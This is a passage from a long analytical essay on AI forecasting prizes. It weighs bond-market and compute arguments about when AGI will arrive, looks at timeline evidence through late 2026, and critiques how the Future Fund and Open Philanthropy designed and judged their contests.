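Only one of the six winning essays, *AGI and the EMH*, was about timing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to infer the date of AGI from the bond market. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.

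Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be very rich soon has little reason to put money aside now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people expect either, lenders become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises. The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the risk of death, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

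The next premise is that real rates were low. At the end of 2022 the American 30-year rate was 1.6%, and a year earlier Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%. So if markets are efficient, AGI was probably not close. If markets are not efficient, anyone who knew AGI was close could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Nobody was certain about AGI, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with probabilities in it, using the fund's own 15% for catastrophe.

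| Forecast | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 |

If the model is right, investors clearly did not expect AGI within ten years. But the model is much less useful against Beckstead, because it cannot show whether investors put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 10% or 20%. Moving from 20% to 10% changes the predicted rate by 0.6 points, while the actual rate rose by about two points during 2022 alone, which the essay attributed mainly to inflation, war and monetary policy. Even with no chance of AGI, the model predicted a rate of 2.8%, well above the actual one.

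In *On AI and interest rates*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that investors had any belief about AGI. He argued that hardly anyone trading bonds had considered it, and that the few who expected it had better investments available, such as shares in AI companies. He pointed out that stocks did not peak until 20 February 2020, weeks after some people had begun preparing for COVID-19. A commenter on the original essay defended the market on the grounds that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. But if investors wait for that kind of confirmation, rates will move only when AGI is close, and low rates in 2022 are weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2043.

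*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that a bet on rising interest rates ties up money until the winner is either dead or so rich that the payout hardly matters.

Matthew Barnett disputed the formula's prediction itself. In the discussion under Schukraft's list of winners, he suggested that news of AGI might make people save more, because they expected to live longer or feared missing out on enormous relative wealth, and that rates could then fall. This objection is more serious than Mowshowitz's, since it would break the link between rates and AGI even in a perfectly efficient market. A related objection is that AI might create new goods worth saving for. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* quotes a reply that extra consumption tends to matter less as people get richer, and that new goods have historically weakened this tendency but not reversed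 it.

Sanders defended the essay, arguing that investors' indifference is at least some evidence because they have strong financial reasons to be right. He conceded that it was not conclusive, since investors had recently mispriced chip companies, and he preferred to look at better-informed people. He estimated that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and AI companies' valuations and hiring were far below what that would justify. His version of the argument avoids Barnett's objection and most of Mowshowitz's. He would also have to treat a large rise in those valuations as evidence that AGI is closer.

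### The case that 20% was too low

The pseudonymous porby wrote *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* for the original prize and gave a median arrival date of about 2030. The essay begins with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which did a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produced and so could not solve division problems beyond a certain length in one go. Yet it could write working code and keep a story consistent. From this, porby concluded that much of what people call intelligence might need surprisingly little computation, and that letting models work in steps could take them much further without another breakthrough.

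The supply of hardware was growing too. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had risen 25-fold in six years, and porby was more than 90% confident that existing hardware was already enough for AGI, given the right software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had put the probability of a related claim, that AGI would be cheap enough to run by 2043, at 16%, so the two sides disagreed most about computation. porby also didn't expect progress to stop if one design reached its limits, because others seemed able to match the transformer, the design behind GPT-3.

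porby's best argument was a test of consistency. Imagine somebody whose median is 2080 and whom recent progress has surprised. Undo the effect of each surprise, and that person must once have held a median so late that they would probably never have believed it. Beckstead's midpoint of about 2083 makes him almost exactly this person, if progress had surprised him. He wrote that deep learning impressed him enough not to rule out AGI within five to ten years, but not enough to move him dramatically from his other models. Davidson's prior, by design, ignored most of what AI systems could do, so Beckstead needed to make a large adjustment for it somewhere.

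Many of the numbers in porby's essay were intuitions, as porby admits, and finding it hard to imagine a world without AGI in 2043 is weak evidence that AGI will arrive by then. The essay also deals mostly with when someone could build AGI, and much less with how long AGI would take to change the economy.

Jacob Cannell, another entrant, compared brains with artificial neural networks by the total computation used to train them. He estimated a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, which implies a still higher chance by 2043. If Beckstead had accepted that estimate, the prize would have been $1.5 million.

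Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which he had meant for the prize, argued that Cotra's 2020 model gave too little weight to early dates. He said he collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the result, which is some protection against working backwards from a conclusion. In December 2023 he added that even his aggressive forecast had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

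### The forecast in late 2026

Without new evidence, Beckstead's probability should have fallen as time passed without AGI. His curve put about 4% on AGI arriving by now, and removing that leaves 16% for the years until 2043. To justify 45% today, the evidence since 2022 would have to multiply the odds by a little over four.

There has been a lot of evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Those tasks are mostly software tasks. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range, and measures how often AI agents complete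 real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3%.

A factor of four seems reasonable for this. Rapid gains on paid work are what one would expect if AGI were to arrive by 2043, and the superforecasters' misses on AI progress are further evidence for it. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up but that her original date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Aschenbrenner had moved much further by June 2024, when his essay series *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

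Forecasts for particular milestones are still unstable. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Within months, the group reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some people also reject the whole trend. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) gave AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032, arguing that current systems learn too slowly and that making them larger would not fix this. The jump on the Remote Labor Index shows how much paid work AI can do despite learning slowly, though it does not refute him.

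None of this means that AGI in the prize's sense has arrived. The best agent still falls short of a professional on nearly three-fifths of the freelance projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 25% chance that by 2032 AI would do every task better than a human, but they expected the automation of every job to take far longer. *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that they had not thought carefully about the difference between the two questions, or that they expected customers to insist on humans for some jobs. The second explanation would matter little for the prize, which allowed for a few jobs that machines could not do.

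The list by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders shows how much the probability still depends on the definition of AGI. Progress since 2022 bears mainly on their steps about algorithms, learning and running costs. Even if we generously treat all three as certain, their other probabilities give only 10% for 2043, because robots, chip production, regulation and war could each hold AGI back. But if AI that automates science would transform the world without mass-produced robots or a huge expansion of chip production, those two steps are no longer needed and the probability rises to 38%, almost double Beckstead's 20%.

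## Was paying people to change the funder's mind a good design?

A sound argument about AI could still win nothing, because it had to concern one of the three probabilities, come to Beckstead's attention, and change his estimate enough. He suspected that these terms might defeat the prize's purpose, and within hours of the launch he asked readers to predict what would stop the fund from getting entries that changed its mind. Their replies, under the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, contain most of the objections to the design.

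### Payment by threshold

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted the fund to pay a fixed amount for each bit by which an entry moved the fund's probabilities, where one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds. He argued that thresholds make the award depend on the order of entries. If two essays move the fund past a threshold only in combination, the second might win the whole prize. If two strong essays push the fund in opposite directions, neither wins. Thresholds also add risk, since few people would value a 10% chance of $500,000 as highly as a certain $50,000.

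His most serious complaint was that thresholds reward one-sided argument. Suppose an entrant knows of one consideration that would multiply Beckstead's odds of catastrophe by four and another that would divide them by four. Publishing only the first would raise Beckstead's probability from 15% to 41% and win the entrant $500,000, while publishing both would leave it at 15% and win no large prize. Under Sempere's scheme, the entrant would earn something for each consideration.

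The fund's payments for moving the 15% were also uneven when measured in bits:

| New credence | Payment | Size of shift, in bits | Payment per bit | Highest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $500,000 | 1.2 | $410,000 | 91% |
| 35% | $500,000 | 1.6 | $310,000 | 43% |
| 3% | $1.5 million | 2.5 | $600,000 | 88% |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 4.1 | $370,000 | 20% |

The last column follows from a rule of coherent belief. Anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now, so a person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. If q is the chance that Beckstead's credence ever reaches 75%, those futures alone contribute q × 75% to the average, so

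q × 75% ≤ 15%, and therefore q ≤ 20%.

That limit covers everything he might ever learn, including from the catastrophe itself. By his own estimate, three months of essays were far less likely to change his mind that much. An entrant already sure of catastrophe could expect a better chance, but still needed evidence three times as strong as an optimist needed for the same $1.5 million.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, defended paying mainly for large shifts in the funder's probabilities, because a shift a tenth as large is worth about a hundredth as much. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and splits its budget evenly between projects suited to each case. If its probabilities change to 51% and 49%, it moves 1% of the budget, and that money does about 1% more good than before, a gain of one part in ten thousand. If they shift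 by ten points, it moves 10% of the budget, and that money does about 10% more good, a gain of one part in a hundred.

His example assumes that each doubling of spending on a problem adds the same benefit. Lukas Finnveden accepted the result but noticed that it depends on who values the change in the funder's view. Someone who already believes the probability is 60% will think the first percentage point of change is the most valuable, perhaps ten times as valuable as the funder thinks, because it redirects the worst-spent money.

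Cotton-Barratt's argument justifies a payment that rises steeply with the size of the shift, but not one that jumps at a threshold. By his rule, an essay that moved Beckstead from 15% to 34% would earn about $450,000, or 90% as much as one that moved him to 35%, but the fund guaranteed nothing for it. Beckstead and his colleagues could pay for intermediate shifts and could split a prize between entries that together crossed a threshold, which answers part of Sempere's complaint, but entrants couldn't count on either because both were discretionary.

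Sempere's scheme also has problems. An entrant could publish a misleading argument, collect the payment, and collect again for refuting it. Bits are also a poor guide to decisions. A shift from 3% to 1.5% is one bit, as is a shift from 33% to 50%, but the second should change a budget much more. Sempere granted that big shifts might be far more valuable, but replied that what a funder most values is a separate question from what it should reward. He thought paying people to provide information was harder to distort than paying them to change minds.

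Pablo Stafforini pointed out that confirming a belief has value too. A funder who becomes surer of a 15% estimate can reasonably spend more now, because there is less reason to wait for better information. Beckstead answered that a prize for confirming beliefs would be hard to explain simply, and that the best way to become surer was to see the best arguments for a very different view. That is a good answer if people submit such arguments, but if nobody does, the funder can't tell whether no good ones exist or nobody found it worthwhile to write them down.

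A month before the prize opened, Wildeford warned in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022) that people cannot treat their finances as a series of fair bets, and that many cannot afford months of unpaid work. He recommended more small awards. Open Philanthropy's contest was closer to this design, paying six winners fixed sums with no threshold to reach.

The research on prizes, which the research group Rethink Priorities reviewed for Open Philanthropy, does not clearly favour either design. In a field experiment with 184 participants in a software contest, a single prize produced more novel work than several smaller ones. But another study found that over successive contests, a single prize discouraged people who had won nothing the first time. Rethink Priorities found only a weak link between the size of a cash prize and the results, and advised funders to put more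 effort into prestige. Nearly all of this evidence concerns inventions and software, where a judge can test whether an entry works.

### The funder as judge

Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, started writing an argument that the risk was higher than 15% but got stuck. He had probably read most of the same arguments as Beckstead, so their disagreement had to come from some other belief, and he didn't know which. Beckstead referred him to the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises and said it would help to explain how they should differ. Habryka learned from this which numbers to dispute, but little about why Beckstead found them reasonable.

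The commenter nostalgebraist had the same difficulty from the sceptical side. Open Philanthropy's expert reviewers had already criticised the reports behind the 20%, and Beckstead had not said why their criticisms hadn't persuaded him. The further entrants' views were from the fund's, the more they had to explain and the less likely they were to win, so the prize gave the least incentive to the people the fund could have learned most from. Yonatan Cale, another commenter, feared that the fund would then take the lack of good replies as evidence that it was right.

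Cale thought that changing Beckstead's mind would take a conversation, and an exchange on the blog of one entrant, Trevor Klee, supports him. Klee argued that the 20% should fall below 2%, because an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, or a military takeover of the research, would probably stop AGI from arriving by 2043. A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation calculated that such an event would have to be about 95% likely and reduce the chance of AGI by about 95%. Klee agreed, so his general argument now depended on two specific estimates.

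Beckstead also joined in, because Klee had objected to giving exact probabilities for something so uncertain. Beckstead said he wanted people to be "thoughtfully explaining your bets", as an investor might when valuing a start-up that has no revenue. In their announcement, Beckstead and colleagues had foreseen conversations like this with likely winners, but only after an essay had attracted attention.

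The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the choice of judges in both competitions. He asked the Future Fund to include some judges who worried less about AI than effective altruists usually do. When Schukraft and Favaloro announced that only Open Philanthropy's own people would judge the new contest, he argued that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they deliberate. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put one or two of its own members on the panel and fill the other places with outside experts.

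A commenter, Larks, replied that the aim was to inform Open Philanthropy, and only Open Philanthropy could tell what had informed it. If it put a social conservative on the panel, an essay might win by appealing to her without teaching the funder anything. Schukraft had considered outside judges and rejected them for a similar reason. But he shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that his colleagues might miss an excellent point if its author wrote in an unfamiliar style.

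Larks is right about what the contest was for. But Thorstad was asking whether an argument that Open Philanthropy finds convincing is actually convincing, and the funder's own reaction can't answer that question. David Mathers went further and asked why a funder should act on its own opinion when it could adopt the judgment of a more varied group. One reason is that the funder would choose that group using the beliefs in question.

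The Future Fund's panel of superforecasters was a sensible compromise, because it could reward an argument even if it hadn't changed Beckstead's mind. But the panel would see only entries with many votes or nominations, and most voters read the same few forums. Open Philanthropy had no such panel, though its judges disagreed widely with one another and came from both its global health team and its team focused on the long-term future. It kept the judges' names secret, however, so entrants couldn't find out what Habryka had wanted to know.

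### Questions the prize left out

Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the fund might need to focus on "entirely different aspects of the problem". Michael Dickens noticed that nobody could win a large prize by showing this, or by showing that some other danger was more pressing. He thought it would be very hard to convince the fund to cut its 15% estimate to 1.5%, but much easier to convince it that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it believed. Either change would make each dollar spent on AI a tenth as valuable.

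A commenter called weeatquince listed other arguments that seemed to be excluded: that the danger comes mostly through one route (such as a war between great powers), that nobody can do much about it, or that long-range probabilities should carry little weight in decisions. Some of these might still have earned one of the guaranteed $50,000 awards for informing the fund's overall view. Beckstead told Dickens that the prize was an experiment, and that the fund had begun with questions it could communicate and judge cleanly. The drawback was that an entrant could show the fund was spending its money badly without changing any of its three numbers.

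Even a question about probability can miss what matters for strategy. David Johnston compared two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. One chose 50% because they have no idea. The other sees a 50% chance that a particular theory is true, namely that more capable AI always ends in disaster unless it is extremely well aligned with human interests. The second person has a reason to consider halting AI development, while the first person's estimate gives them no guidance on what to do.

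The fund also narrowed the range of entries with a rule against rewarding analysis that it thought harmful to publish. Grant Fleming thought that a strong case for later AGI might be that researchers were neglecting some essential component, and making that case would mean naming the component. The fund did offer a private form for such entries, so the rule was less of an obstacle than he feared.

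*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (Emrik, 2022) objected to asking for forecasts at all. It argued that a large reward for one narrow task might pull people away from work they thought more useful, especially in a field where nobody knows which approach is best, and that even a perfect forecast of catastrophe would do nothing to prevent it. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster, replied that this forecast might help prevent one, because the fund could turn almost entirely to AI if it learned that the risk was very high. Emrik agreed that particular facts like this would usually outweigh the general argument, and a day after publishing had become less sure of the argument's importance. That left the conditional claim that forecasting is wasteful when no likely answer would change what anyone does.

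The Future Fund was ready to redirect its grants according to the answers, so this condition did not hold for it. The condition holds more often elsewhere. In 2026, effective altruists were still arguing about whether nearly $100 million in forecasting grants had improved any decisions. Defenders of the grants replied that the most important cases were confidential.

There is a little evidence on whether the money displaced other work. porby, who had a part-time grant for AI safety, commented on Schukraft's first notice of the new contest that the prize essay had replaced only work unrelated to AI. The essay would almost certainly not exist, porby added, without the prize or some other payment. Klee said that he would have written his for nothing, or for far less. He thought that people already enjoyed arguing about AI online, and that money was needed instead for the tedious job of making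 everyone's assumptions explicit in a single model. He suggested hiring 20 postdoctoral researchers for six months, which at $70,000 a year each would have cost about $700,000.

Beckstead did not believe that such a group could give the subject a solid basis, and said that the fund would certainly organise one if he did. He also said that if the fund learned no more in those three months than in any other three, that would be evidence that the prize had not been needed. FTX went bankrupt before this test was complete.

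### Who could realistically enter

Linch Zhang, a researcher at the time, thought that three months suited people who already had a counterargument in their heads or in an unfinished draft. If the best objections did not yet exist, he doubted that anyone with a job would work them out in time. He would have allowed six months or a year, though he gave his own diagnosis a probability of less than 50%. By accident, entrants got roughly the time he wanted, a little over eight months from the announcement of the prize, although nobody knew the rules for much of that period.

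Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues would put off people outside the community. It relied on a very long report split across several Google Docs and on a concept with the acronym PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement), and it used phrases such as "all of this AI stuff". The fund hoped to attract experts who considered the whole subject foolish, but they were the readers most likely to stop reading at these points.

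Some commenters also disliked having to publish on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The rules later included a form for submitting work published elsewhere, which the fund would then link to from the EA Forum. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, defended the forums, arguing that their votes and comments would help the judges find good essays among hundreds. Guy Raveh replied that the experts there mostly shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic, so relying on them would introduce bias.

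The research supports Raveh. Rethink Priorities described a study of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, in which people were more likely to solve a problem if their expertise was distant from it. Another study, of about 10,000 software contests, found that having more competitors reduced each one's effort but improved the best result when nobody knew which approach would work.

The fund would not promise to read every entry, which made the dependence on votes worse. One commenter, Finngoeslong, asked that an intern spend at least ten minutes on each, and noted that about half of the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy competition had received almost no votes or comments. The later contest attracted 135 essays, so ten minutes each would have taken less than 23 hours.

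Schukraft and Favaloro fixed this by having a screening panel look at every essay without knowing who had written it. Every entry made in good faith went on to the judges, who chose at least 24 finalists. But Schukraft and Favaloro also warned that the judges would find it harder to engage with anything over 5,000 words. Thorstad thought that a contest seeking original research should encourage entries of the usual length for such research.

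### What the contest did to its judges

Five of the six winning essays were about the risk from AGI. Ted Sanders had expected three on risk and three on timing. He acknowledged that the rules had never promised an even split, but said that people who wrote about timing would have liked to know that the judges cared more about risk.

The winners also leaned the same way, towards lower risk or later AGI. When a reader asked Schukraft how much less worried Open Philanthropy had become, he said that it had no single view and that the essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The sceptical tilt didn't surprise him, because the contest had been looking for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook. That explains only part of the tilt, because some judges put the risk of catastrophe as low as 5%, and a good argument for 90% would have challenged them far more than another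 argument for 1%.

His answer also suggests that if Beckstead had reacted to the best entries as Open Philanthropy's judges reacted to theirs, his odds would probably not have moved far enough to meet the Future Fund's threshold for a large prize on either question the two competitions shared. The fund would have kept the large sums that brought the prize publicity, and given the smaller awards to work that informed Beckstead without changing his mind much.

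Small shifts can still be useful, but outsiders could not see where they had occurred. Schukraft named the winners without saying which of their arguments had persuaded anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers therefore could not tell which points the judges had found useful and which had only clarified a disagreement, and he expected most of the effort to be wasted. Another reader asked whether any submission had changed a judge's probabilities or identified a crux, and said that a plain no would also be worth knowing.

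Michael Cohen, later one of the winners, had proposed a remedy in a November 2022 comment on Schukraft's notice. He recommended that anonymous reviewers send their reviews to the authors, read the replies, and then revise their assessments. Doing this for all 135 entries would have taken a lot of time, but so did writing them. In the discussion under Wildeford's notes, Erich Grunewald guessed that an essay for a similar competition took about 27 hours to write and an hour and a half to judge. At that rate, the contest's entrants spent more than 3,600 hours writing. The judges could have written a paragraph of reasons for each of the six winners in perhaps a day.
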